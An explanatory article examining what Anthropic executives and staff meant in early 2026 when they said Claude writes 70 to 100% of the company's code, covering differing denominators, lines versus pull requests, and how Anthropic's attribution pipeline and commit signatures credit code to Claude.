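# What "percentage of code written by AI" measures in Anthropic's February 2026 claims

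## What Anthropic's people said in early 2026

On 3 February 2026, Mike Krieger, an executive at Anthropic, said that Claude, the company's AI model, was writing practically all of the code for most Anthropic products. He was speaking on stage with Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, at the Cisco AI Summit. ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself* quotes him as saying, "Right now for most products at Anthropic it's effectively 100% just Claude writing."

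A figure like this is the amount of code that somebody credits to AI divided by all the code they counted. In the weeks around the summit, other people at Anthropic put it at 70 to 90%, 90%, about 80% and 100%, but few of them were talking about the same code.

Krieger's statement has two qualifiers. "Most products" excludes at least some products, as well as code that never becomes part of a product, such as the code Anthropic's researchers use to train and test models. "Effectively" allows for a remainder that he thought too small to matter. Much of the press coverage omitted both qualifiers.

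### Lines, commits and pull requests

Nearly all of these statements use a few terms from software work. A program is a collection of text files, and a line of code is one line in those files. When programmers want to keep their changes, they save them as a commit, which carries an author's name and a short message. To add commits to the team's shared codebase, a programmer opens a pull request, or PR, a proposal that somebody usually reviews. If the team accepts the proposal, it merges the PR, which adds the new code to the shared codebase.

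Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, the program through which Claude does this work. Its creator, Boris Cherny, explained in Latent Space's *Claude Code* that it runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. There it can read a project's files and run commands. The user describes what they want in ordinary language, and Claude Code edits the files and runs the program to see whether it works. People at Anthropic use "Claude" and "Claude Code" more or less interchangeably when saying who wrote something.

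In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 27 December, Cherny counted 259 PRs of his own over the previous thirty days, containing 497 commits, with 40,000 lines added and 38,000 removed. He said Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, had written every line. That is between eight and nine PRs a day, each with about two commits and 150 added lines.

### Krieger's remark and the headlines

Krieger described much bigger PRs. According to India Today's *Anthropic says AI writing nearly 100 percent code internally* (2026), he said that Anthropic now routinely produced PRs of 2,000 to 3,000 lines, particularly in its fast-moving Labs team. A reviewer would need a long time to read one properly, and Krieger went on to say that the company had "created all the right scaffolds around it to let us trust it", meaning the checks and tools that surround the model. ITPro reported that he described one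 of these as Claude itself acting as a hostile reviewer, which finds security holes in his PRs and suggests ways to restructure the code.

Krieger's job at the time had some effect on what he could see. Many reports named him as Anthropic's chief product officer. Cisco's session page, *Enterprise & AI*, listed him as Lead of Anthropic Labs, although the biography further down the page still gave the older title. Labs develops new products. Cherny, who started at Anthropic on the Labs team, credited it with Claude Code and the company's desktop app in *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, an episode of The Light Cone, the podcast of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The head of Labs works around new code, written mostly since the tools got good. Krieger presumably still knew the rest of the product range well, but the PR sizes he quoted came largely from Labs.

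Within ten days, news reports had broadened Krieger's claim from "most products" to Anthropic's code as a whole. India Today's headline on 9 February referred to code "internally", and the article said AI was writing almost 100% of the code at Anthropic. It quoted the second half of Krieger's sentence, about scaffolds, but omitted the first half, which contained the words "most products". On the same day, Singh (2026), in *‘Claude Writing Claude’*, wrote that Claude "now writes nearly all of Anthropic's code". Three days later, Mahadik (2026) dropped the "nearly" in *AI now writes 100% of Anthropic's code*, a piece for the Financial Express in Delhi. The news app Inshorts later published *Great engineers more important than ever*, with the 100% figure in a subordinate clause of the headline, as if readers already knew it.

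The reporters had a basis for this. In the same conversation, Krieger also said, "Claude products and Claude code are being entirely written by Claude," without "most" or "effectively", and both India Today and the Financial Express quoted that sentence. A journalist who had only that line could fairly write that Claude writes all of the code in Claude's products, though "all of Anthropic's code" would still be a stretch. People rarely add "most" by accident, so the qualified version is the better guide to what Krieger would defend if pressed.

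Cisco's accounts of the day don't help to choose between them. Its blog post about the summit summarises Krieger's session with a different quotation, about software as "a living, breathing system", and leaves out the percentage. Cisco's newsroom recap lists "100% AI-written code" among the highlights of the whole event, without linking it to Krieger or Anthropic. The best check on ITPro's wording is India Today's quotation about the scaffolds, which matches the second half of ITPro's sentence word for word.

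### The other statements

Cherny had used the 100% figure before Krieger did, in a January reply on X to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, quotes the reply: "For me personally, it has been 100% for two+ months now." Cherny added that he no longer made even small edits by hand, and that he had shipped 22 PRs the day before and 27 the day before that. On 19 February he told the host of Lenny's Podcast that he had not edited a single line by hand since November (transcript in Versolexis, *Head of Claude Code what happens after coding is solved Boris Cherny*). He said on The Light Cone that Claude Code had written perhaps 10% of his code when Anthropic released it in February 2025.

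Cherny's claim is the easiest of the 100% claims to believe, because he was talking about himself and would know whether he had been typing code. It is also the least representative, because he invented the tool and runs the team that builds it.

His X reply also contained a second, vaguer number. Nolan reported it as "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of the company being AI-generated. But the extract in the devby.io article *No longer writing code* shows that the reply opened with a remark about "the Claude Code team itself", and that its first numbered point began "We hire mostly generalists". So "we" seems to mean Cherny's team, and "pretty much 100%" may well have been a figure for that team which Fortune's reporter applied to the whole company. The devby.io article also gives the company-wide reading. On 2 February, the day before Krieger's session, eWeek's *‘I Don’t Write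 Code Anymore’* (2026) gave the figure as 100% of engineers' "production code" at Anthropic and OpenAI, meaning code that runs in real products or in systems that a company depends on.

An Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune lower figures for the same article, saying that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code company-wide and that Claude Code wrote about 90% of its own code. By these figures, Cherny's statement was about ten points too high if he meant his team, and ten to thirty points too high if he meant the company.

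In the same month, Anthropic itself stated that "across teams, 70–90% of code is now being written with Claude Code assistance". The range appeared in *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, a post introducing a feature that lets customers track how much of their code Claude Code helps to write.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview published on 13 February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked him how close AI was to doing software engineering. Amodei answered that the 90% prediction had come true, "at least at some places", and named Anthropic as one of them. He was referring specifically to lines of code, and he called the share of lines "a very weak criterion" for how much of engineering had been automated.

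Four days later, on The Light Cone, Cherny also said that the 90% prediction for Anthropic had come true. He then gave a range of 70 to 90% across the company, "depending on the team", and said it was 100% for many individuals. In early March, in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (2026), he put the company's average at "something like 80%".

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Whose code | Verb | Share | Source |
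|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Boris Cherny, on X | His own | "written by Claude" | 100% | Nolan |
| January | Boris Cherny, on X | His team's, or the whole company's | AI-generated (reporter's paraphrase) | "pretty much 100%" | Nolan |
| January | Anthropic spokesperson | The whole company's | AI-generated (reporter's paraphrase) | 70–90% | Nolan |
| January | Anthropic spokesperson | One product, Claude Code | written by Claude Code (reporter's paraphrase) | about 90% | Nolan |
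| January | Anthropic, company post | All teams' | "written with Claude Code assistance" | 70–90% | Anthropic |
| 3 February | Mike Krieger | Most products' | "just Claude writing" | "effectively 100%" | ITPro |
| 13 February | Dario Amodei | Lines of code at Anthropic and at some of its customers | the model "writing" | 90% | Patel |
| 17 February | Boris Cherny | The whole company's, team by team | "written by Claude" | 70–90% | The Light Cone |
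| 19 February | Boris Cherny | His own | "written by Claude Code" | 100% | Versolexis |
| 4 March | Boris Cherny | The whole company's, on average | Claude Code "writes" | about 80% | The Pragmatic Engineer |

### Whose code, and which verb

Much of the disagreement between the rows comes from differences in whose code they cover. The firm 100% figures cover either one man's code or the code for a group of products. Nobody gave a figure above 90% for the whole company, unless Cherny's "pretty much 100%" referred to the company.

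The range of 70 to 90% probably reflects differences between teams, though Fortune's wording might suggest uncertainty. The range follows "across teams" in Anthropic's post and precedes "depending on the team" in Cherny's statement, so the lowest team was probably at about 70% and the highest at about 90%. An average of 80% is consistent with that, and Cherny's March figure is no sign that Claude's share had fallen since February. Amodei's 90% fits the leading teams better than it fits "Anthropic", because the company as a whole could only reach 90% if nearly all of its code came from those teams.

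Krieger's remark is harder to reconcile with the other statements. Fortune had published the spokesperson's figure of about 90% for Claude Code only five days earlier. The people who build Claude Code are presumably the keenest users of AI coding tools in the company, so it would be odd if they were still at 90% while most other products had reached 100%.

He may have been rounding. Anthropic's people seem relaxed about rounding. One example is Cowork, the company's agent for people who don't program, which Cherny's colleagues built in about ten days. In January Fortune reported, citing Cherny, that the team had built it "largely" with Claude Code. In February Cherny said on The Light Cone that Claude Code had written 100% of it. Both statements can be true, since building a product involves plenty of work besides writing its code, but they give different impressions of how Cowork was built.

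Krieger may instead have meant the newest products, the ones closest to Labs. A product started in late 2025, such as Cowork, contains no code from the years when people wrote all the code by hand.

A third possibility is that Claude wrote nearly everything in the products and much less elsewhere. If, hypothetically, product code made up half of Anthropic's code and Claude wrote all of it, Claude would need to write only 60% of the other half for the company's average to be 80%. That agrees with Cherny's figure for March but not with his figure for February, which put every team between 70% and 90%, so at least one of the statements must be inexact.

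"Written by Claude" and "written with Claude Code assistance" are different claims, and the second is broader. If Claude wrote a line, it assisted with that line, but it can also assist with lines it didn't write. A programmer might ask Claude Code for a draft and then retype half of it, or write a function by hand and have Claude fix one bug. For the same body of code, the share written *with* Claude should therefore be at least as high as the share written *by* it.

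Yet the company's post and the spokesperson's statement to Fortune give the same range, 70 to 90%. The post applies it to code written with assistance, and the statement, in the reporter's paraphrase, applies it to code that AI generated. Most likely both figures come from one internal measurement and the wording changed. If so, 70 to 90% is close to a ceiling on the share of code Claude wrote by itself across the company, and the true share is lower. However, Anthropic describes its method for customers as conservative, counting only high-confidence cases as assisted. A count like that could miss some of Claude's work, but it would have to miss a lot for the true share to be 100% when the count shows 80%.

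When AI writes "effectively 100%" of the code, people write almost none of it. At 90% they write one line in ten, at 80% one in five, and on a team at 70% nearly one in three. A team in which people still write nearly a third of the code works in a recognisably older way than one where nobody has typed a line since November, and Anthropic seems to have had both kinds of team that winter.

Later figures have stayed in the same range. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of the new production code it merged at more than 80%. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the share for the Claude Code team was roughly 90% in October, the same figure the spokesperson had given for Claude Code in January. It is unclear which code Anthropic was counting each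 time, since Claude was said to be writing effectively all of the code for most products in February but about 80% of the company's code in March.

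## Which code is counted

Two people can agree on which lines Claude wrote and still report very different AI shares if they include different code in the denominator.

An invented month at an invented company makes this easier to see. The company's code that month falls into four groups.

| Kind of code | Lines | Lines by Claude | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code in products | 400,000 | 392,000 | 98% |
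| Other merged code | 500,000 | 350,000 | 70% |
| Auto-generated files, also merged | 100,000 | 0 | 0% |
| One-off scripts, never merged | 1,000,000 | 980,000 | 98% |

The other merged code might be internal tools or programs for training models. Auto-generated files are files that an ordinary, non-AI program produces from other files. Lock files, a common example, list the exact version of every outside library that a project uses, and a tool rewrites the list whenever a library changes. A one-off script is a short program that someone runs for a single job, such as drawing one chart, and never merges.

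| What goes in the denominator | Claude's lines / lines counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Products only | 392,000 / 400,000 | 98% |
| All merged lines | 742,000 / 1,000,000 | 74% |
| Merged lines without generated files | 742,000 / 900,000 | 82% |
| Merged lines without generated files, plus scripts | 1,722,000 / 1,900,000 | 91% |

Every row describes the same month of work, in which people typed 178,000 lines and Claude wrote 1,722,000, yet an executive could truthfully quote 98% or 74%. These numbers were invented to resemble Anthropic's, so the resemblance is not evidence about Anthropic. But they show that "effectively 100%", 90%, "something like 80%" and a figure in the seventies could all describe one company in one month.

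### Merged lines or all useful code

In October 2025 the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published Ryan Greenblatt's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which gives separate estimates for merged code and for all useful code at Anthropic. Greenblatt was responding to an interview in which Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic that AI wrote 90% of the code. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei answered "on many teams" and added "not uniformly".

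Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines across Anthropic, though he thought the share was around 90% on a minority of teams. He expected a share closer to 90% than to 50% if all code of any use were counted, including scripts run only once. He warned that this broader share was hard to measure and could depend heavily on what was included.

Greenblatt said he relied on public statements and private conversations with people at Anthropic. The public statements included Amodei's in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. An Anthropic employee had also claimed 90% at The Curve, an AI conference, but Greenblatt had come to think the employee's claim was plainly false. None of the public statements contains the number 50, so it must have come largely from the private conversations. Greenblatt is a well-connected outsider, but readers cannot check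 his guess because he did not say how many conversations there were or what the employees had seen.

The figure of 50% in October 2025 fits what Anthropic later published. The company put Claude's share of merged code in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026, and the October figure is about midway between the two in both time and size. Amodei's September range of 70 to 90% is harder to reconcile with these figures. The company's spokesperson gave the same range four months later. If both ranges described merged lines across the company, Claude's share did not grow over a winter in which Cherny, for one, stopped typing code altogether. More likely, Amodei was including code that Greenblatt left out, or was thinking of the teams that used Claude most.

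Greenblatt also wrote down which code ought to count, in order to judge whether Amodei's prediction had come true (he concluded that it had not). He wanted to count code from the kind of work that human employees "sometimes do or might otherwise have done". The practical measure would probably be what gets committed to the relevant repositories, the stores that hold a project's code and its history. He left out three things:

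- code that models write during reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores
- synthetic data, meaning material that a model generates for training other models
- probably, one-off code that nobody merges, although ideally he would have included some of it

An AI company needs exclusions like these more than a bank does. A model practising on programming tasks can presumably produce more code in a day than the whole staff, and if all of that counted, the AI share would be close to 100% even if employees wrote all the company's products by hand. Greenblatt also drew a distinction within the work of creating practice tasks for training. Code that Claude writes to develop a task counts if an employee might plausibly have done that work, but not if a model is generating tasks by the thousand, which no employee would do.

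His definition is also generous in counting code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI, as long as it is the sort of thing people write. His example was a web page for viewing the results of an experiment. A commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* on the forum LessWrong pointed out the problem: "The denominator isn't fixed." If a tool is good at generating some kind of code, people sensibly ask for more of it, and the AI share rises without the tool replacing much human coding. If Claude wrote another million lines of scripts in the invented month and people typed the same code as before, the AI share of merged code and scripts would rise from 91% to 94%.

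Leaving scripts out doesn't remove the effect, because merged code can also be inflated. Another commenter, who found Greenblatt's 50% plausible, had seen small changes in which the tests, comments and extra error handling were five times as long as the "real" code. If a person types 100 lines of real code and Claude adds 500 lines of that kind, Claude has written 83% of the change. The commenter thought the extra lines usually had some value, though not much. Anthropic's denominator has certainly grown. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so the number of lines per engineer not credited to Claude may not have fallen.

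### "More than 80%" and its footnote

Greenblatt had urged Anthropic to publish its figure somewhere more official than an interview and to explain how it was measured. Anthropic partly did so in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which put Claude's share of the code the company merged at more than 80% as of May 2026. In the third footnote, Favaro and Clark explained why this was lower than the figures Anthropic's leaders had given in public.

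Favaro and Clark wrote that the leaders' estimates that Claude wrote 90% or more of the code included "scripts and experimental code". Their own figure covers only lines merged to production, which partly explains the difference. Greenblatt had therefore been right, eight months earlier, to suspect that the choice between counting merged code and counting all useful code mattered a great deal.

It would take a lot of scripts to close the gap, though. In the invented month, Claude wrote 82% of the 900,000 merged lines, excluding generated files. If Claude wrote 98% of the scripts, the company would need 850,000 lines of them to bring the overall share up to 90%. A research company might well produce that much, since every experiment needs its own small programs for preparing data and plotting results, but Anthropic has not published the amount.

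Favaro and Clark gave two further reasons for calling their figure conservative. One is that the company's attribution pipeline, the software that decides whether to credit a line to Claude, has gaps. When it misses a line that Claude wrote, it counts that line as not written by Claude. If the invented company's pipeline missed one in twenty of Claude's merged lines, Claude's measured share of all merged lines would be about 70% instead of 74%.

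The other reason is that Anthropic leaves auto-generated code in the denominator, where it lowers Claude's share even though no person typed it. Readers therefore can't get the human share by subtracting Claude's share from 100%. At the invented company, Claude wrote 74% of all merged lines, people wrote 16%, and ordinary programs generated the other 10%. Likewise, if the AI share at Anthropic is 80%, people typed at most one line in five, unless the pipeline also credits Claude with lines that people wrote, an error the footnote does not discuss.

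How much this matters depends on how many generated lines Anthropic merges, which it has not disclosed. If one merged line in nine came from a generator, 80% of all merged lines would equal 90% of the lines that Claude or a person wrote. The official figure and the leaders' estimates would then agree even without counting scripts.

Anthropic follows a different rule when it measures its customers' code. According to the documentation for its customer dashboards, it excludes files generated by other programs: lock files, the output of code generators, everything in build output folders, and saved test data. It also excludes lines longer than 1,000 characters, since a machine probably wrote them. Of the remaining lines, the dashboards count only "effective" ones, which excludes blank lines and lines containing only a bracket. A customer with code identical to Anthropic's would therefore probably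 see a higher AI share on its dashboard than Anthropic reported for itself in June.

The same dashboards also show "lines of code accepted", the number of lines from Claude Code that users accepted while working with it. This count can include code that is never merged. If a programmer accepts 300 lines and later deletes them all, the dashboard still shows 300. There is no matching count of lines that people typed, so the figure can't be used to calculate the share of code written by AI.

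Generated files may also explain why the figures for Claude Code differ. The spokesperson's January figure, which Nolan reported, was about 90%, and the October figure was much the same. But in June, a week after the company-wide figure of more than 80%, Fortune (2026) quoted Cherny as saying, "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code." The team probably didn't go back to writing code by hand over the summer. Suppose instead that 40,000 of the invented company's generated lines belong to its products. Someone thinking about who writes the product code would say that Claude writes 98% of it, but a system like Anthropic's would include the generated lines in the total and give 392,000 out of 440,000, or 89%. Cherny was presumably speaking from experience and the spokesperson from a measurement, so both could be right.

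If so, Krieger's remark is also less puzzling. He could call most products "effectively 100%" while the measured share for Claude Code was 90% if he meant that people working on those products had nearly stopped writing code.

### Lines added or net change

A count of lines can also be gross, meaning all lines added, or net, meaning lines added minus lines removed. In the December 2025 post that Willison reproduced, Cherny described a month in which Claude Code added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. The gross count for that month is 40,000 and the net count is 2,000.

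Some of the 38,000 lines counted as removed may have been edited rather than discarded. When a programmer changes one word in a line, the usual tools record the old line as removed and the new one as added, so a month of revision produces large totals for both. Cherny's totals don't show how much of his work was revising code, writing new code or clearing out old code.

For Cherny alone the AI share is 100% either way, because Claude made all of the changes. For a team the choice matters. Give him an imaginary colleague who types 2,000 new lines by hand that month and removes none:

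- By lines added, Claude wrote 40,000 of the team's 42,000, or 95%.
- By net change, Claude contributed 2,000 of 4,000, or 50%.

Net change doesn't give extra credit for rewriting the same code, but it is negative when someone deletes more than they add. Had Claude removed 41,000 lines instead of 38,000, its net contribution would have been minus 1,000 lines, and a negative share of the code is meaningless. Anthropic's customer dashboards use added lines, and "lines merged" in the June footnote most likely means the same. Counting added lines can count a line three times if Claude writes it and then revises it in two later PRs. If Claude's code needs more revising than a person's, and Claude does the revising, its share goes up.

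All of these figures are shares of *new* code. Headlines tend to confuse this with the share of all existing code, as Ghosh's did in June when it referred to 80% of the code "used in Claude". If the invented company had five million lines of pre-AI code and kept them all, Claude would have written 12% of the codebase after the month in which the company merged a million more. Anthropic is young and rewrites its code quickly, so its old code is probably disappearing faster than in this example. Even so, the June figure supports only the claim that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's new code, not that it wrote 80% of the existing codebase.

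### Teams, projects and pull requests

A company can calculate the AI share of all its code pooled together, or calculate the share for each team and average the results. A LessWrong commenter imagined nine simple web apps that AI writes entirely and one codebase of valuable algorithms that people write mostly by hand. Averaged over the ten projects, the AI share is about 90%. Suppose that Claude writes all of the 10,000 lines merged into each web app in a month, and that people type every line merged into the algorithms codebase. The pooled share is 98% if those people merge 2,000 lines that month and 50% if they merge 90,000.

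Pooling gives the most weight to whoever merges the most lines, and at Anthropic those are likely to be the people who use Claude most. A small group that works slowly on difficult code hardly affects a pooled figure. Averaging over teams gives that group as much weight as any other. Cherny did not say which kind of average his "something like 80%" was. Greenblatt's 50% and the June figure are both shares of pooled lines, so one can compare them with each other.

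Other figures count PRs, which can be any size. Anthropic's customer dashboards count a merged PR as "with Claude Code" if it contains at least one line that Claude Code helped to write. If ten PRs have 100 lines each and Claude wrote ten lines in each, the AI share is 100% by PRs and 10% by lines. Counting PRs can also understate AI's share of the lines. If Claude writes one PR of 3,000 lines, the size that Krieger called routine, and people write nine PRs of 20 lines each, the AI share is 10% by PRs and 94% by lines.

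Krieger himself has used PRs as the unit. In an earlier interview, transcribed in Lenny's Podcast's *Mike Krieger*, the host introduced him by saying that AI now wrote roughly 90% of the company's code. In the same opening, Krieger gave a lower figure for PRs, saying that Claude Code generated over half of "our pull requests", and by then "probably over 70%". Lenny's Newsletter's summary of the episode applied the 90% to "Claude's code" and left out that Krieger had been talking about PRs.

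According to Anthropic's *Q&A*, a video conversation between Cherny and Spotify's chief architect, AI now authors 73% of Spotify's PRs. This figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's "more than 80%" because Spotify's is a share of PRs and Anthropic's is a share of lines. Comparing them would require knowing how big the PRs are and what criteria Spotify uses to call one AI-authored.

The unit is also unclear in Anthropic's latest figure. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in the amended prospectus for its stock market listing, made public on 2 November, stated that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Companies word a prospectus more carefully than they speak on a podcast, because they can be sued over what it contains. But a "contribution" might be a line, a commit or a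 PR. If it is a line, and Anthropic counted as it had in June, Claude's share rose by several points over the summer. If it is a PR, the June and September figures measure different things, and Claude's share may not have risen.

Anthropic has also measured Claude's share of work instead of code, and that figure is much smaller. That same September, the company said Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

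### What Krieger's words allow

In the sentence that ITPro quoted, Krieger gave no denominator and didn't mention lines, PRs, a time period, or whether anyone had measured the share. But he was talking about products, so the explanation in the June footnote, that leaders were including scripts and experiments, doesn't really apply to him. "Right now" points to new code rather than the whole codebase. "Just Claude writing" rules out a loose count in which one line from Claude makes a whole PR count. It also contrasts Claude with people, so he was probably not thinking of lock files. The closest match in the invented month is the top row of the second table, 98% of merged product code, excluding generated files.

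"Most products" is a count of products, regardless of size. For example, a company might have seven small, new products and three older, much larger ones. Each small product has 10,000 lines merged a month, 99% of them written by Claude, and each large one has 110,000, 75% of them by Claude. Krieger could accurately say of this company that for most products it was effectively 100% Claude, but Claude's share of all the merged lines would be 79%.

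## How a line of code is credited to Claude

Anthropic has not published how Krieger arrived at "effectively 100%", or whether anyone at the company had measured it. The best public guide to how such a measurement would work is the method Anthropic sells to its customers. Since January 2026, companies on its Team and Enterprise plans have been able to connect Claude Code to GitHub, where many software teams keep their code, and see how much of their merged code Claude Code helped write.

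Anthropic probably measures its own code in a similar way. In the post that launched the feature, it wrote that "contribution data" had helped it quantify Claude Code's impact on its own teams, and two sentences later it gave the 70–90% figure. It used the same term for the data customers get. The two systems can't be identical, because they treat auto-generated files differently, but both presumably work by comparing merged code with what Claude Code wrote.

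### Matching merged lines to sessions

The comparison relies on records of which files Claude Code edited in each session and what it put in them. A session is one continuous stretch of work between a user and Claude Code. Customers who have arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data can't use the feature, presumably because there would be no records to compare.

When a team merges a PR, the software goes through roughly these steps, which Anthropic sets out in the documentation for Claude Code:

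1. It takes the lines that the PR adds.
2. It drops the generated files and trivial lines that the dashboards leave out. A line needs more than three characters to count.
3. It finds the sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and 2 days after it.
4. It normalises the text, which means trimming spaces, standardising quotation marks and turning capitals into lower case.
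5. It looks for each added line in what Claude Code wrote during those sessions.
6. It counts the lines that match, and all the countable lines.

Normalising matters because many teams run a program that automatically tidies the layout of their code. Without normalising, changing single quotation marks to double ones would stop a line from matching. But normalising also hides some real corrections. In most programming languages `Order` and `order` are different names, so a person can fix a crash by changing one capital letter, and that fix won't affect the count.

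Anthropic says little about how the matching works, except that it uses "multiple strategies". It does give one rule for code that people have edited, which is that Claude Code gets credit for the whole line unless the final version differs from Claude Code's by more than 20%, in which case it gets no credit.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose Claude writes this line, which is meant to let adults through:

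`if customer.age > 18 and customer.has_consent:`

A programmer notices that it shuts out people who are exactly 18, and changes `>` to `>=`. That adds one character to a line of 46, or about 2%, so Claude Code keeps the credit for a line that was wrong until a person fixed it. Now suppose the programmer leaves the bug alone but prefers the word "buyer" to "customer", and changes it in both places. The program behaves exactly as before, yet the change takes ten single-character edits, about 22% of the line, and Claude Code loses the credit. (This assumes that the software measures the 20% in characters, which Anthropic doesn't specify.)

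The matching step counts a line only if it appears, more or less unchanged, in something Claude Code wrote, so a function that somebody typed by hand after Claude explained it doesn't count. If Anthropic's own figure of 70–90% of code written "with Claude Code assistance" came from a count like this, it is closer to the share written by Claude than the word "assistance" suggests.

### An invented pull request

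Suppose a programmer merges a pull request that adds 420 lines. A lock file accounts for 220 of them, and blank lines and lone brackets for another 50. That leaves 150 countable lines.

| Where the lines came from | Lines | Credited to Claude Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote them, and they match a session | 110 | Yes |
| Claude drafted them, and the programmer rewrote them heavily | 15 | No |
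| Claude wrote them more than 21 days before the merge | 10 | No |
| The programmer typed them from scratch | 15 | No |

Claude Code's share by lines is 110 out of 150, or 73%, although Claude wrote the first draft of 135 lines, or 90%. A PR counts as "with Claude Code" if even one line matches, so this one counts in full toward the PR measure.

The fairest answer is probably none of these. The ten old lines are Claude's by any ordinary standard and are left out only because the PR was open for too long. The 15 rewritten lines are harder to assign. If they belong to the programmer, Claude wrote 120 of the 150 lines, or 80%.

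The 73% also doesn't show how much the programmer corrected Claude's code. The dashboard would look the same whether the programmer left all 110 matching lines exactly as Claude wrote them or fixed a small fault in every one.

How often lines fall outside the window depends on how quickly a team merges its code. In the month Cherny described, he merged eight or nine PRs a day, so very little of Claude's code would wait three weeks to merge. At a bank where changes wait a month for approval, Claude could lose credit for many more lines. At Anthropic, Claude probably loses more credit to heavy rewriting than to the window, unless people there have mostly stopped rewriting its code, as Cherny says he has.

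The customer metrics miss some of the code Claude writes. They cover only people who use Claude Code through their company's claude.ai account, not those who use it through Anthropic's developer platform or another company's service. They also miss code copied from an ordinary chat with Claude, because it doesn't come from a Claude Code session. Code from a rival AI tool is counted the same way as code a person typed. If a customer's dashboard shows 73%, people may therefore not have written all of the other 27%.

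### Lines that Claude gets by mistake

The matching can also give Claude too much credit. A programmer might tell Claude to put `MAX_RETRIES = 5` at the top of a file. The line will match Claude's output, although the programmer composed every character of it. The software compares text, so it can't account for who had the idea or directed the work.

Other lines can match by chance. Programs are full of short, standard lines such as `return None` and `else:`, which are long enough to pass the three-character filter. If Claude wrote `return None` in a file last week and a person types it in the same file today, the software may credit the person's line to Claude. Searching only the sessions that edited the same files makes such errors less likely than searching across a whole codebase would.

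Moving code creates a similar problem. If Claude moves a function that somebody wrote by hand in 2023 into a new file, the PR lists the function's lines as added, and they appear in Claude Code's session because Claude had to write them out again. Claude then gets credit for code a person wrote, unless one of Anthropic's undisclosed strategies corrects for this.

Anthropic doesn't explain why it includes the two days after the merge, when no session that starts after a merge can have written the merged lines. It may be allowing for records that arrive late. But if someone asks Claude to rework the file the next morning and Claude reproduces parts of it, those parts could match lines that a person had typed.

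Anthropic describes the customer metrics as "deliberately conservative" and an underestimate of Claude Code's real impact. Whether that holds for a particular company depends partly on what share of the code Claude writes there. If the software missed 5% of Claude's lines and wrongly credited Claude with 5% of everyone else's, it would overstate Claude's share at any company where Claude wrote less than half the code.

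| Claude's true share | Claude's lines that the software catches | Other lines credited to Claude | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 20% | 19% | 4% | 23% |

With the same error rates, the software understates Claude's share at the first company and overstates it at the second. When Claude writes nearly all the code, there are few human lines to credit to it by mistake, so the software misses more of Claude's lines than it wrongly adds. Anthropic is like the first company, so an underestimate is believable there. A customer that has just started using Claude Code has less reason to assume that its figure is too low.

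This also makes it unlikely that Krieger was reading from a dashboard. On a team where Claude wrote every line, software that missed one line in twenty would report 95%. To report "effectively 100%" for most products, it would have to miss almost nothing, and Anthropic has admitted that its pipeline has gaps. Misses could also explain the difference between Cherny's 100% for Claude Code and the spokesperson's 90%, either together with the generated files or, if the pipeline missed one in ten of Claude's lines, on their own.

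### Signed commits

A simpler way to count is to use the signatures Claude Code adds to its work by default. When it makes a commit, it ends the commit message with a co-author trailer, a line that names Claude as an additional author. It also puts "Generated with Claude Code" at the bottom of the PRs it opens. Anyone who can see a project's history can count these signatures without access to session records.

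But users can switch the signatures off. On 17 February, two weeks after Krieger's remark, Velazquez (2026) showed how in *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits*. Setting two options to empty text removes the trailer and the PR footer. Velazquez's stated reason for doing so was a "clean commit history". Someone who does this can keep using Claude as before, but their measured AI share falls to zero.

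A trailer also covers a whole commit, no matter who wrote each line. If Claude made all the commits in the invented PR, a count of signed commits would credit Claude with all 150 lines, including the 15 that the programmer typed from scratch. If the programmer made the commits by hand, Claude would get credit for none.

barazany.dev's *How We Measured 65% AI-Written Code (And Why Lines Don't Matter)* describes one company's pilot with 30 to 40 engineers, in which 65% of commits carried the trailer. Some of the engineers had worked entirely in Claude Code but committed manually out of habit, so their commits had no trailer. When asked, they insisted that Claude had written every line. The write-up therefore treats 65% as a minimum. That holds for the share of commits Claude contributed to, but not necessarily for the share of *code* it wrote, because a commit with the trailer can contain a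 lot of human-written code.

Another argument in the write-up is that commits are a better unit than lines, since a commit is closer to a piece of finished work. This has some merit. A two-line fix for a serious bug may well be worth more than a commit that adds 500 lines of routine tests, yet the tests count for 250 times as much when measured in lines. But people differ in how often they commit, and an agent that commits after every small step will appear to have done more work than a person who commits once a day.

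Amplifying, a website that tracks the use of AI coding agents, counts signatures across public GitHub. It found 3.2 million commits signed by Claude in the week ending 8 November 2026. Calculating an AI share would require dividing that count by the number of all public commits in the same week. The count is also a minimum, because Amplifying can't see private projects, where companies keep most of their product code. Signatures also disappear in a squash merge, which combines all the commits in a PR into one.

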